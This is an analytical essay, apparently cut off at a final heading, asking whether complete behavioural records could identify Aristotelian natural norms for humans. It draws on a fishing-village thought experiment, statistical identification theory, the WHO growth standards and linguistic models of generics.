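# Whether behavioural data can identify natural norms for human beings

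## What the question asks

In moral philosophy, Aristotelian naturalism holds that goodness in human beings is one form of the soundness found in all living things, so an unjust person is defective in roughly the way that an oak with shallow roots is. Philippa Foot, Rosalind Hursthouse and Michael Thompson developed its modern form from a suggestion Elizabeth Anscombe made in 1958. If they are right, the kind of creature humans are determines a standard for human beings. This report asks whether anyone could find out what that standard is by recording what humans do.

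Suppose that in a village of two hundred people, nearly everyone who lands an unusually large catch of fish shares it with the neighbours. One woman salts hers and sells it all in town. An observer who sympathises with Foot thinks something is wrong with her, as there is with a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt. Another observer thinks she is the only healthy person in the village, and that life there has trained an ordinary human appetite out of everyone else.

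That admiring verdict has a long history. Thrasymachus and Callicles, two speakers in Plato's dialogues, argued that justice as people ordinarily understand it is mere convention, and that taking it seriously is a vice in a human being. Thompson (2004), in *Apprehending Human Form*, describes the just person, on their view, as a kind of human bonsai. Thompson also thinks Callicles accepts the general shape of Aristotelian naturalism, since Callicles too appeals to human nature against custom. So both observers of the village can believe in a natural standard for human beings, though they disagree about its content.

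If both observers had a complete record of every catch for three generations, who got what, every reproach, the reasons people gave when asked why they shared, and how the children of the sharers and the keepers turned out, they might well agree about all of it. What in the record would show which of them is right about the woman?

### Life forms and natural norms

A life form, in this literature, is the kind of life an organism has, and one describes it by describing how such organisms live. Thompson calls a general statement of this sort a natural-historical judgment. Field guides and nature documentaries are full of these judgments, such as "bobcats breed in the spring" and "oak trees have deep and sturdy roots". Their standard form is "the S does F". Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, points out that the bobcat statement can be true even if some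 bobcats do not breed in the spring. The exceptions can even be in the majority. Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, give the example of the nine-banded armadillo, which "has four legs" even if injury or disease has left most living armadillos with three.

A short inference takes such a judgment to a verdict on one animal:

- The nine-banded armadillo has four legs.
- This nine-banded armadillo has three legs.
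- So this armadillo is missing a leg.

Calling a leg "missing" does more than count legs, since a snake has none and isn't missing any. The conclusion also doesn't mean that the animal is unusual, which is all that would follow if the inference began from "most armadillos have four legs". An armadillo with an exceptionally keen nose is unusual too, and nobody would call it defective for that. A natural norm is the standard that a true natural-historical judgment sets for individual members of the kind. A natural defect is an individual's failure to be or do what belongs to its life form.

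Foot added that judgments about a species' traits set natural norms only if those traits have a function in the life of the species. In plants and non-human animals, that function has to do, directly or indirectly, with self-maintenance or reproduction. The peacock's bright tail, for example, attracts mates. By contrast, Foot did not think a blue tit would be any the worse for lacking the round blue patch on its head.

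Levy (2009) brings out two features of Foot's animal cases that matter for the village. First, a slow deer is defective even on a day when a swift deer runs into a trap, because the evaluation depends on the general role of speed in the life of deer, not on how things turn out on one occasion. Second, a defect need not hurt the animal that has it. The free-riding wolf may eat very well, and a honeybee that does not dance to tell the hive where the food is may suffer nothing. By the same reasoning, the woman with the fish could be prosperous and content and still be defective, so her prosperity neither refutes nor supports Foot's sympathiser.

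Thompson distinguishes five forms of judgment about living things. The table sets them out for the armadillo and the villager. The villager's column gives the judgments of the observer who sides with Foot.

| Form of judgment | Armadillo | Villager |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of a life form | This is an armadillo. | She is a human being. |
| Natural-historical judgment | The armadillo has four legs. | Human beings share windfalls. |
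| Vital description | This armadillo is digging for food. | She is selling her catch. |
| Judgment of natural goodness or defect | This armadillo is defective in having only three legs. | She is defective in keeping it all. |
| Judgment of natural standard | An armadillo is defective if it lacks a leg. | A human being is defective if he or she keeps a windfall. |

A vital description describes an individual as doing something that only living things do. The admirer of Callicles accepts that the woman is a human being and that she is selling her catch. He rejects the other three entries in her column and can replace them with his own inference: the human being keeps what it gains, these villagers give it away, so these villagers are defective. His inference has the same form as the armadillo's and the one on Foot's side, so logic can't settle which is right. The dispute depends on which general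 statement about human beings is true, and on how anyone could know.

Philosophers have had several reasons for extending this pattern to the human will. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, asked what could give sense to a moral "norm" for people who no longer believe in a divine lawgiver. She thought the norms of a society would not do, given what such norms can be like, and that looking for norms in the laws of nature might lead one to eat the weaker. But man has a certain number of teeth, which is the number for the species rather than the average among men, and she suggested that perhaps man "has" certain virtues in the same way. Foot, who had planned to call her book *The Grammar of Goodness* (Lott 2018, *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*), built a theory on this parallel. She argued that one structure of judgment runs from plants and animals through human faculties to goodness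 of the will. Hursthouse thought it crucial that ethics treat human beings as part of the natural, biological order. Thompson's reason concerns authority. Someone who criticises an act as bad manners appeals at most to convention, whereas someone who criticises it as unjust means to point to a reason that the agent really has. If will and practical reason are powers like sight, which can work well or badly in a creature of a given kind, then to call an act unjust is to say that these powers are working badly, which would account for the difference.

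The move has a drawback, which Anscombe and Thompson both acknowledge. Anscombe observes that a "norm" in the sense in which a full set of teeth is the norm for human beings is no longer anything like a law, and that people who wanted a law without God have not got one. Thompson concedes that the immoralists might be exactly right about Martians. The life form of another intelligent species might be so different from ours that justice has no place in it, and a Martian who ignored justice would then be perfectly sound.

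This concession about Martians seems to me the best reason for taking behavioural evidence seriously here.

If justice belongs to human life but might not belong to Martian life, then its place in human life is a contingent fact about one species, and people ordinarily discover such facts by observation. Thompson describes a naturalist who works out the life form of an unfamiliar jellyfish entirely from observation, and he grants that dentists' knowledge of human teeth is empirical in the same way. He denies that all knowledge of the human life form is like this. Still, anyone who holds that a record of behaviour could never reveal a natural norm for human beings needs to explain why conduct differs from teeth.

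### What it takes to identify an answer

The two observers want their record to *identify* the answer. In statistics, data identify an answer when no other answer is compatible with the same data, given the stated assumptions.

Suppose two coins can be weighed only together, on a scale whose readings vary slightly. After a thousand weighings, the average settles at 12.0 grams. This establishes the coins' total weight but not the weight of each coin. They might weigh 6 and 6 grams, 5 and 7, or 1 and 11, and each pair would produce the same readings. Another million weighings would make the total more precise but would not show how it is divided between the coins.

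After the first three weighings, the evidence had two problems, and only one of them got better. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated them in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the article that introduced the term. He wrote that inference can go in two steps, first from the observations to the probability distribution they come from, and then from that distribution to the structure behind it. To study the second step on its own, he imagined that the investigator already knows the distribution perfectly, which no finite set of observations would allow. Whatever remains unknown after that is not due to a small sample. In practice, according to Manski in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, but more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem. The investigator needs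 either a different kind of data or stronger assumptions.

With the coins, one remedy is to weigh one of them alone, which would provide a different kind of data. The other is to assume that the coins are equal, perhaps because they look alike, which would give 6 grams each. But the joint weighings don't support that assumption, since they fit 5 and 7 just as well. Assuming only that coin *a* is the heavier gives a weaker result, that *a* weighs between 6 and 12 grams. The total can be known without either remedy. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto contain the general lesson that often one cannot know everything but can know some informative function of the unknown quantities.

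The same idea applies when the unknown is not a number. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identification for any case in which someone tries to learn one thing from another. Let *S* be the set of all the ways things might be. For each member *s* of *S*, let λ(*s*) be what an investigator would observe if things were that way, and let θ(*s*) be the answer the investigator is after. An observation ℓ identifies the answer if θ(*s*) is the same for every *s* with λ(*s*) = ℓ. If θ(*s*) differs among them, its possible values make up the identification region. For the coins, *S* contains the possible pairs of weights, λ gives the sum and θ gives the weight of coin *a*.

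For the village, λ(*s*) would be the complete behavioural record, everything that people do and say, described without calling any of it sound or defective. θ(*s*) would be the natural norm for human beings. The record identifies the norm if no two members of *S* have the same record but different norms. Nobody disputes that a 5-gram coin and a 7-gram coin are possible, but it is much less clear that there could be two human species alike in everything they ever do, one of which is sound when it shares and the other when it keeps. A defender of natural norms may exclude such a pair from *S* because, on this view, a life form just is a way of living. The critic will answer that excluding the pair is itself an assumption, not derived from the record.

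### The thesis and the steps of the inference

The thesis under examination is that no neutral description of what people do determines what is characteristic or defective for human beings without prior normative assumptions.

"Fixes" means "identifies", so the thesis is about records of any length. If the observers had seen only three of the woman's catches, they could not tell whether she always keeps her fish or had a bad month, but more seasons of watching would settle that. The thesis is that longer records would not settle the dispute over whether she is defective, which is like the dispute over the separate weights of the coins in this respect. "Characteristic" is meant in the sense of a natural-historical judgment, not as "common". "Neutrally" rules out entries such as "she selfishly kept the fish", which would put the verdict into the evidence. It allows an entry saying that a neighbour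 called her selfish, because making that remark is something a person did.

"Normative assumptions" is the least settled of these phrases. It comes from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who proved that behaviour does not reveal an agent's preferences without some assumption about how rational the agent is. They use the phrase for assumptions that observation alone cannot supply about what an agent wants or how rational it is. An assumption about which ways of living are sound for human beings looks similar but is not obviously the same thing, and the thesis depends on its being similar enough.

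The thesis is compatible with there being natural norms and with people knowing some of them. It is also compatible with records being useful, since a record might rule out all but a few candidate norms. It is therefore milder than the philosopher Tim Lewens's charge against Foot and Thompson that nothing seems to make one natural-historical judgment true and its competitor false. Lewens calls this a problem of underdetermination, meaning that incompatible answers fit all the evidence. Lockhart and Lott observe that this can be read as a worry about whether there is any fact of the matter, or as a worry about how anyone would know it. Only the worry about knowledge bears directly on the thesis. To refute the thesis, a defender of natural norms would need one case in which a neutral record, with no normative assumption added, leaves only one possible verdict on some piece of human conduct.

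For the woman and her fish, an inference of that kind would have to go through these steps:

1. Choose the cases and describe them. Someone has to decide whether the record covers this village or all human beings, whether small children and people in a famine count, and whether what the woman did goes down as "keeping", "saving" or "trading".
2. Generalise. That 199 villagers share is a fact about 199 villagers. The inference needs "human beings share windfalls", in the sense in which the armadillo has four legs.
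3. Separate aim from mistake. Perhaps the woman wants money and is getting it. Perhaps she wants her neighbours' goodwill above everything and has badly misjudged how to keep it. The same sale of the same fish fits both.
4. Assign a function. Sharing might insure the villagers against poor catches, or it might let successful fishermen show off. On Foot's account it sets a natural norm only if it plays the right sort of part in human life.
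5. Add assumptions wherever the record has left more than one answer open, for instance that whatever keeps a village fed through a bad winter is sound in a human being. Anyone who adds one then has to say where it came from, because if it came from a prior view of how people ought to live, the record did not identify the norm.

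## Choosing whose behaviour counts and how to describe it

Before anyone can generalise about the villagers, someone has to decide whose behaviour to record and how to describe it. Either decision can settle part of the dispute about the woman before any analysis begins.

### Growth charts and the children behind them

A child is small only in comparison with some group of children, so doctors who call a child small have to decide whose data to use. In 2006 the World Health Organization (WHO) published growth charts for children up to the age of five. The researchers behind the charts set out to derive a norm from measurements, and their published papers are detailed enough to show how they did it.

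The charts replaced one that WHO had recommended since the late 1970s, which drew only on children from the United States. Most of the infants measured for it had been fed formula. In the early 1990s, a WHO working group plotted 226 breastfed infants on the old chart and found that their average weight fell relative to the chart between the second month and the twelfth. A clinic that trusted the chart might have decided that a healthy breastfed baby was failing to grow. The measurements were accurate, but the babies seemed to grow slowly because of the infants they were being compared with. In a review that began in 1993, WHO concluded that the chart did not adequately represent early childhood growth.

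WHO could have fixed this by measuring a large cross-section of the world's children, rich and poor, bottle-fed and breastfed, but it decided against that because it wanted a standard rather than a reference. Mercedes de Onis and Cutberto Garza explain the distinction in the foreword to *WHO Child Growth Standards* (2006). A reference describes how some group of children grew at a particular time and place, while a standard defines how children *should* grow. A child's departure from a standard is therefore much stronger evidence of abnormal growth than departure from a reference, though de Onis and Garza complain that people often use references as if they were standards.

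The resulting Multicentre Growth Reference Study ran from 1997 to 2003 in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. Its design paper, *The WHO Multicentre Growth Reference Study* (2004), gives a combined sample of about 8,500 children. Fieldworkers followed one group from birth to 24 months, visiting each home 21 times, and surveyed another group aged 18 to 71 months. To enter the first group, a baby had to be from a single birth, born at term, with no significant illness and no known environmental or economic constraint on growth. The mother had to be a non-smoker and willing to feed the baby wholly or mainly on breast milk for at least four months, introduce other foods by six months, and continue some breastfeeding until at least twelve months.

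These rules excluded most families. Lartey, Bhandari and colleagues (2006), in *Enrolment and baseline characteristics in the WHO Multicentre Growth Reference Study*, report that fieldworkers screened 13,741 mothers and newborns for the group that started at birth. About 83% were ineligible and another 5% refused, which left 1,743. Only 888 of those kept to the feeding and no-smoking rules, and WHO included only these pairs from this group in the growth standards, about one in fifteen of those screened. In Brazil, Ghana, India and Oman, the most common reason for exclusion was low socioeconomic status. Among the older children, similar rules excluded 69% of 21,510.

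A sample like this would be useless for describing how children in those six countries were growing. The study's claim about how children should grow came from its admission rules. The statisticians could have fitted equally smooth curves to measurements from the families who were turned away. Those curves would have described how poorer children and smokers' children grow, and nobody would have offered them as a target. De Onis and Garza are open about this, and write that the standards "explicitly identify breastfeeding as the biological norm". The study could not have discovered that norm, because breastfeeding was a condition of entry.

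These choices do not make the charts arbitrary. WHO had evidence that breastfeeding benefits infants' nutrition and immunity, and that smoking harms both growth in the womb and milk supply. The rules for including individual babies also selected mainly for the conditions in which they grew, not their size, so the rules did not determine in advance what the measurements would show. Babies who were small at birth could enter if they were born at term, because leaving them out would have distorted the bottom of the curves.

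WHO did, however, consider size earlier, when it selected the sites. Local investigators had to show that fewer than 5% of one-year-olds in the relevant population were stunted, wasted or underweight, and nobody can classify a child as stunted without some prior idea of how tall children should be. The evidence about breastfeeding likewise depends on counting resistance to infection as a benefit. These assumptions do no harm in practice because parents, doctors and governments already roughly agree on what a healthy baby is. The study made that agreement much more precise.

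The same project also recorded something closer to behaviour, the ages at which children reached six motor milestones. For *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006), fieldworkers visited 816 children in five of the countries (all but Brazil), monthly in the first year and every two months in the second. The researchers gave each milestone a window, from the age by which 1% of children had reached it to the age by which 99% had. The window for walking alone is 8.2 to 17.6 months. About nine in ten children reached five of the milestones in the same order, and 4.3% never crawled on hands and knees.

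A nine-month window does not count against natural norms. Lockhart and Lott point out that a true natural-historical judgment can specify a range. Sea otters, for example, have between 600,000 and 1,000,000 hairs per square inch, so an otter with 900,000 is not defective in this respect.

The babies who never crawled are a harder case. They were over four times as common as babies who walked later than 17.6 months, and they belonged to a sample chosen for health. Someone with no prior view about crawling will conclude from the figures that it is optional for human infants. Someone already convinced that human infants crawl will think that the admission rules failed to exclude 35 unhealthy babies, and could make crawling a condition of entry to the next study, which would then seem to show that every healthy baby crawls.

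Suppose the two observers of the village copy WHO's method and record only people who grew up with nothing constraining their development. The one who sides with Foot leaves out people who grew up in hunger, war or neglect. If the woman who sells her fish had a miserable childhood, her conduct doesn't count. The admirer of Callicles thinks the worst constraint on a human being is being told from infancy that keeping things is shameful, so he leaves out the 199 villagers who share and includes the woman. Both observers apply the rule sincerely, but they disagree about what counts as a constraint. Thompson describes the quarrel with Callicles as a dispute over which kinds of upbringing damage a human being. For babies' weight, people had agreed on the healthy conditions before they measured anything. In the village, the observers would have to assume the answer they hoped to get from the record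 before they could decide whom to include.

### Woodcock's mutants

Even if the observers dropped the admission rule and counted everybody, they would still have to decide how to interpret an individual who behaves differently from the rest. It isn't always safe to treat such an individual as an exception.

Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, presses this point with cases from evolution. Meerkats rely on sentinels that call when a predator appears, and a meerkat that never calls lacks something that belongs to its life form. But at some stage a meerkat gave alarm calls when its companions did not, perhaps before the calls did much good. That animal could be described as defective or as the start of a new norm, though it would be odd to call it defective for doing what makes its descendants sound. The same question arises for every trait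 that is now typical of a species. Woodcock includes human sympathy, since some remote ancestor felt more of it than was then typical.

A defender of natural norms could reply that each stage in a species' history has its own norms, and accept the odd result that the first meerkat to give alarm calls was defective by the norms of its day. Woodcock objects that this implies that mutations that plainly help the species are defects, and leaves little room for norms to improve.

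A more promising answer is that the naturalist can revise the account of the life form to accommodate an atypical animal, since natural-historical judgments do not summarise a population. This is easy when a meerkat calls louder than the others, because it does better at something meerkats already do. The first vervet monkey that gave a special call for eagles is a harder case, because it had found a new way for vervets to avoid predators. The naturalist can't simply declare that whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce is sound, because the theory would then be about survival by any means, when it was supposed to be about living well as the kind of thing one is.

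Woodcock uses the emu to illustrate the problem with revising our conception of a kind. Emus descend from flying birds, among which unusually small wings are a defect. Once naturalists think of the emu as a flightless bird, the same small wings count as a sensible saving of resources. The judgement changes because the naturalists have revised their conception of the bird's kind, although the individual bird is the same. Woodcock concludes that on this view "we author the content of natural norms", even though observation helps to test and revise what we write. He does not think the mutants refute the view, since the naturalist has an answer to each of them. But if the people describing a kind author its norms, a record of behaviour cannot identify those norms.

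"Author" may be too strong a word for the person who describes a species. Lockhart and Lott hold that a natural-historical judgment is true when the world contains the living parts and processes it describes. On their view, someone who reclassifies the emu is recognising a change that has already happened in the birds. That seems right for emus today, since a whole population feeds, flees and breeds without flying. The view is much less helpful for the first small-winged bird, because a complete record of that bird's generation would fit both "flying birds, one of them defective" and "birds beginning to live on the ground".

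The observers could wait to see whether keepers or sharers prevail, but only if they assume that what later generations do determines whether an earlier individual was sound. Whether the woman with the fish was sound or defective might then depend on how her great-great-grandchildren behave. Even if keepers did replace sharers over the centuries because they left more children, a naturalist who does not count survival by any means as living well would still have to ask whether human beings had acquired a new way of living well or had gone wrong in large numbers.

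### Describing what a living thing does

Even if the observers agreed on whose behaviour to record, they would have to choose their words. The most cautious policy would be to record only physical events, such as the movements of arms, fish and coins. Thompson has an argument that so much caution would leave them with nothing to study. Lockhart and Lott call it a transcendental argument, which means an argument about what has to be in place before a certain kind of thought is possible at all. It goes in three steps:

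1. To see a thing as alive is to see it as the subject of vital processes, such as digesting, hunting or reproducing.
2. Physical and chemical facts about an individual, taken in isolation, do not determine which vital process is going on. That depends on the kind of living thing in which they occur.
3. So to see a thing as alive, one has to see it as a member of some life form, however dimly one conceives of that form.

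The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Thompson supports with the example of cell division. An amoeba and a human cell divide in much the same way. An amoeba reproduces by dividing, because the result is two amoebas, but when a human skin cell divides, no new human being appears and the person is only growing or repairing skin. Someone who watched a perfect film of one dividing cell, without knowing what it came from, could not tell whether anything had reproduced.

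Physically different parts can also fall under the same description, as the wings of a dragonfly and a sparrow do. They would still be wings if a predator ate the animal before its first flight. Thompson's diver, who is studying unfamiliar jellyfish, can identify the reproductive organs of a specimen that has never reproduced and will be dissected before it can. He recognises them from what he knows about other jellyfish. Even to say where the animal ends, he has to judge whether a trailing strand is a tentacle, a parasite or waste that has not yet come off.

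This creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes to derive natural norms from a record of behaviour. Suppose the record of the village is strictly neutral and contains only physical events, such as a mass of fish moving from a boat to a basket and, later, some metal discs moving from one hand to another. It does not describe anyone as fishing, eating, selling or sharing. Because it contains no vital processes, it offers nothing to generalise into a judgment of the type "the human being does F". Suppose instead that the observers write "she is selling her catch". This record does contain a vital process, but if Thompson is right, the observers could recognise it only because they already had some conception of how human beings live. The record would then already contain judgments about the life form it was supposed to reveal.

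Lockhart and Lott accept the first half of this. They agree that no general set of physical or chemical facts entails a judgment about a life form. But they deny that the second half is a problem. They think it would be one only if observers began with bare individuals and had to infer the life form from them, which is how they reconstruct one of Tim Lewens's worries about natural-historical judgments. In their view, nobody ever observes a living thing as a mere individual. They imagine an ornithologist who sees an unfamiliar bird swoop from a tree and scoop up a mouse, and judges that it is hunting. He can't name the species, but he can think of it as "this sort of animal" and form a first opinion about how this sort of animal gets its food. He then uses his idea of the kind to interpret each bird he sees, and corrects that idea if further birds show it was wrong.

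This would be circular if the first idea of the kind could never be overturned. In Thompson's jellyfish story, however, observation corrects a first description that is both loaded and false. A diver takes his first specimen for a cross jelly, a species he knows, and thinks it is badly deformed, perhaps by some chemical in the water. He then finds many more like it on the same reef and on another reef many miles to the south, beyond the reach of any such pollution. He concludes that he has found a new species and that his original specimen was sound, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles.

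The correction was possible because the diver had a rival explanation, pollution, and the southern reef counted against it. The observers in the village can look for a comparison group too. Suppose they find a distant village where everyone keeps what they catch. The admirer of Callicles will say that these people have escaped the training that spoiled the first village, while Foot's sympathiser will suspect that some local misfortune has spoiled the second. The diver could check for pollution without first deciding which jellyfish were sound, but it is hard to see how the observers could check for a bad upbringing in the same way.

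### Whether the assumption is normative

An ornithologist has to assume something before he can describe a bird's behaviour as hunting. If that assumption is already normative, the thesis about behavioural records is easily established at the first step.

Someone observing a bird assumes that it belongs to some kind, and that the kind has some way of staying alive. For the most part, this assumption doesn't look normative. Thompson compares the framework to a child's colouring book, in which the outlines are there from the start and the colours come from observation. He thinks the concept of a life form resembles very general concepts such as "object" and "property", which people bring to experience rather than extract from it. Lockhart and Lott add that the argument provides no evidence for any particular claim about a life form, such as how many legs an armadillo has. An assumption with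 so little content is conceptual, and zoologists need it as much as moral philosophers do. If it were enough to undermine a record of human behaviour, it would undermine marine biology too.

A vital description such as "hunting" still implies a standard. If the bird misses the mouse, its hunt has failed, whereas a falling stone that misses the mouse has not failed at anything. Lockhart and Lott acknowledge that talk of life forms is normative in the broad sense that botany and veterinary medicine are, but they say that this kind of normativity does not yet concern ethics or what anyone ought to do. The village example supports them. "She is selling her catch" implies a standard for sales, which the woman would fall short of if she accepted forged coins. It does not imply anything about whether a sound human being would have sold the fish, so both observers can record the sentence and still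 disagree about that.

Other descriptions already assume a norm. One can call a wolf a free-rider only if hunting together is part of how wolves live, so anyone who records the woman as "free-riding" assumes that sharing is part of how human beings live. Her admirer can also build in a norm by writing that her neighbours "surrender" their fish. The observers could keep only the words they both accept, but they would lose more than the obvious insults. They might have to drop "gives" if the admirer insists that people who act under lifelong pressure are not giving anything. They might be left with "hands fish to the neighbours and takes no money for it".

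If "neutral" in the thesis means that the record contains only physical events, the thesis is true, but it is equally true of zebras' kidneys and creates no special difficulty for ethics. The version worth arguing about allows vital descriptions in the record but excludes the disputed verdicts. Thompson's argument does not establish that version, because it requires only the idea of a life form in advance.

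Woodcock cites three defenders of natural norms, Hursthouse, Lott and the philosopher John Hacker-Wright, as accepting that people who interpret their own life form bring values to the task from the beginning. If they are right, an observer choosing between "gives" and "surrenders" will draw on those values, and the record will contain at least one normative assumption before anyone starts counting.

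## Moving from what most people do to what is characteristic

Suppose the observers have settled whose behaviour to record and how to describe it, and they find that 199 of the 200 villagers share their windfalls. Defenders of natural norms themselves accept that Foot's sympathiser can't infer "human beings share windfalls" from this figure alone, because they hold that a natural-historical judgment is not a claim about how many members of a species behave that way.

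### Teeth, tentacles and caterpillars

The simplest illustration is Anscombe's remark that humans have 32 teeth. This is not true of every human, since many people have lost some. As First Things' *humans have teeth and other moral statements* (2012) points out, it is also false of the average human. Missing teeth lower the average, and hardly anyone has extra teeth to raise it.

Thompson adapts the remark to his imaginary jellyfish. The diver who discovers the umbrella jelly writes in his monograph that the adult has 144 tentacles, though 144 is probably not the average number at any time. The monograph also describes how the egg develops into a polyp and the polyp into an adult. Yet each adult lays hundreds of eggs and the population has stayed roughly stable for generations, so only a tiny fraction of eggs can have become adults. Thompson concludes that such judgments are general in a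 way that is very far from statistical. He adds that they don't mean "other things being equal" either, which makes sense, since the conditions an egg needs to become an adult are hardly ever met.

Most monarch butterflies never complete the life cycle that is characteristic of their species. A monarch spends about four days as an egg and then 10 to 14 days as a caterpillar, according to a guide from North Dakota State University (2023). The caterpillar passes through five stages, called instars, shedding its skin as it outgrows it. Over 90% of monarchs die as eggs or caterpillars. Monarch Science's *What monarch caterpillars need to do to survive* explains that a female lays 500 or more eggs, of which only a couple have to survive to replace her and her mate. The death rate varies, and Nail, Stenoien and Oberhauser (2015), in *Using citizen science data to estimate immature survival of monarchs*,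 estimated it over time from 18 years of volunteers' records. But U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service biologists state without qualification that monarch larvae have five instars, and nobody revises that statement when the death rate changes.

The monarch also shows that something can be very common and biologically important without setting a norm for individuals. Most monarchs die early, which helps explain why females lay so many eggs, but a caterpillar that survives is not defective for doing so.

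### Looking for a statistical rule

Showing that "the S does F" doesn't mean "most S's do F" isn't enough, because some subtler rule might still let us infer natural-historical judgments from counts. To test a few such rules, imagine that 100,000 umbrella jelly eggs produce 50 adults, and that 20 of these adults have all 144 tentacles. Assume that the diver is right about the number of tentacles.

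It is false that most umbrella jellies have 144 tentacles, since only 20 in 100,000 (0.02%) do. It is also false of the survivors, since only 20 of those 50 (40%) do. The most common number among adults might be 144 if the other 30 animals have scattered numbers of tentacles, but that would be luck. If some fish always bites off the same four tentacles, and 25 adults are left with exactly 140, then the most common number is 140, and this rule counts the intact animals as abnormal for having four too many.

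"All undamaged adults do" gives the right answer, 20 out of 20, however much the fish eat, but it depends on what "undamaged" means. If the diver defines it physically, as never having lost a part, a seven-year-old who has shed her milk teeth counts as damaged, while a jelly that never grew its last ten tentacles counts as undamaged and breaks the rule. To sort the animals correctly, he has to know which losses and shortfalls are failures in an umbrella jelly, so he has to use the norm he was trying to get from the rule. The WHO researchers did something similar when they decided which babies to measure, but they had outside evidence about feeding and smoking.

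This difficulty has come up before in the philosophy of medicine. Lavin (2019), in *Normality Judgments*, recounts how Christopher Boorse offered a statistical account of normality as part of a theory of health, and how Elselijn Kingma replied that nobody can specify the comparison groups without tacitly relying on normality, function or some other normative concept.

### The best statistical theories

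Three or four failures don't show that every statistical rule must fail, and linguists have much better rules. They call sentences like "dogs bark" generics. Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, describe Ariel Cohen's theory that such sentences have two possible readings. On the absolute reading, the sentence is true if more than half of the relevant individuals have the feature. For "robins lay eggs", the relevant individuals are those that could reproduce by bearing offspring or laying eggs, which excludes males. On the relative reading, the sentence is true if members of the kind are more likely to have the feature than members of other kinds, so "mosquitoes carry malaria" can be true although very few mosquitoes do.

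Cohen's theory can account for the claim that the monarch has five instars. If the alternatives are having four or six, only caterpillars that finish growing are relevant, and they have five. "The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles" fails the absolute test, because only 40% have that number, but it passes the relative test, assuming that other jellyfish rarely have 144. However, if ten of the adults have lost exactly four tentacles, "the umbrella jelly has 140 tentacles" may pass as well. The relative test accepts too many claims to identify norms. It also accepts "mosquitoes carry malaria", although a mosquito without malaria isn't defective.

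Tessler and Goodman replace the two readings with one. They start from the probability *p* that the next member of a kind will have the feature, which they call its prevalence. The sentence is true if *p* is above a threshold θ. "Some" and "most" work in the same way, with thresholds of 0 and 0.5, but a generic has a vague threshold, which the listener treats as equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. The listener also has prior expectations, *P*(*p*), about how common such a feature would be in an unfamiliar kind. On hearing the sentence, the listener updates as follows:

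*L*(*p*, θ | sentence) ∝ [*p* > θ] · *P*(θ) · *P*(*p*)

The square bracket equals 1 if *p* is above θ and 0 otherwise. With θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, a prevalence of 0.3 clears 30% of the possible thresholds, so summing over the thresholds leaves *p* · *P*(*p*). The speaker, who has a view about the real prevalence, then chooses between saying the sentence and staying silent, depending on which would bring the listener closer to it. If *m* is the average prevalence that the listener expected beforehand, the probability that the speaker endorses the sentence works out as:

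*p*^λ / (*p*^λ + *m*^λ)

Here λ measures how consistently the speaker picks the more informative option. About half of robins are female and about half lay eggs, but people accept "robins lay eggs" and hesitate over "robins are female". In nearly all animals half the members are female, so *m* is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5, which indicates neither acceptance nor rejection. Many animals never lay eggs, so *m* is lower for egg-laying. If it is 0.25 and λ is 2.5, close to Tessler and Goodman's estimate, the formula gives about 0.85.

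They tested the model in three sets of experiments with people recruited online. In the first, 100 people agreed or disagreed with 30 sentences about animals, and 57 others estimated how common features were in different species. The estimated prevalence of the feature in the animal accounted for only 51% of the variance in agreement. A version of the model with one fixed threshold for every sentence accounted for 93%, and the version with the vague threshold accounted for 99.8%.

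In the second set, which concerned habits, 150 people read statements such as that Bill had smoked cigarettes three times in the past month, then judged whether "Bill smokes cigarettes" was true. The model explained 89% of the variance across 93 such items, while the stated frequency alone explained 33%. Three times in a year is often enough for someone to count as a person who climbs mountains, but not as a person who runs.

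For the third set, Tessler and Goodman changed people's expectations directly. In one version, participants saw how well several invented herbs made animals sleepy, and then judged the sentence "Herb X makes the animals sleepy" about another herb that worked 20% of the time. Very few accepted the sentence when the other herbs nearly always worked, but at least half did when many of the others had failed and the rest were weak.

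### Accepting a sentence and its being true

Tessler and Goodman offer this as an account of what generics mean, and they have a fairly strong case. If a formula predicts almost perfectly when speakers will agree with a sentence, a philosopher who thinks the sentence means something else needs a reason.

In one experiment, Tessler and Goodman told some participants that Bill had smoked three times in the past month but had quit yesterday. Across all the habits they tested, such discouraging information cut agreement with statements like "Bill smokes" from 85% to 29%, although the past frequencies were the same. Their model accounted for 93% of the variance when it used people's predictions about the future, and for 3% when it used past frequency. So even on the leading statistical theory, a generic expresses an expectation rather than a summary of past behaviour, and that expectation depends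 on what the speaker thinks is causing the behaviour.

Expectations can also be mistaken. The participants in the first experiment supplied their own estimates of prevalence. If everyone wrongly believed that robins bear live young, the model should predict that people would reject "robins lay eggs", and this prediction would be correct even though robins would still lay eggs. Tessler and Goodman could answer that the sentence's truth depends on the real probability rather than the believed one, but they would then need to specify which probability. If disease has left most armadillos with three legs, the next armadillo a naturalist meets will probably have three, while the next one born will have four. Using newborns gives the expected result for armadillos but not for monarchs, because the next monarch egg will probably never become a butterfly. A theorist who switches from "the next one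 born" to "the next one that grows up unharmed" seems to be choosing the probability to fit a norm he already accepts.

The other reason is that people accept many generics that set no norm. They accept both "tigers are striped" and "mosquitoes carry malaria". But in work by the psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues, which Tessler and Goodman cite, participants generally agreed that being striped is one aspect of being a tiger, but not that carrying malaria is one aspect of being a mosquito. Tessler and Goodman grant that different ideas about a kind can go with roughly the same prevalences, and so with the same pattern of acceptance, while supporting different inferences. So two observers of the village can agree on how often people do something, and accept the same sentence about it, but disagree about whether a villager who does otherwise is defective.

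The model is probably close to right about when people will say things like "robins lay eggs". But because it gives the same account of "mosquitoes carry malaria" and "dogs have four legs", it must leave out whatever makes a three-legged dog defective when a mosquito without malaria is not.

### Explaining a trait by the kind

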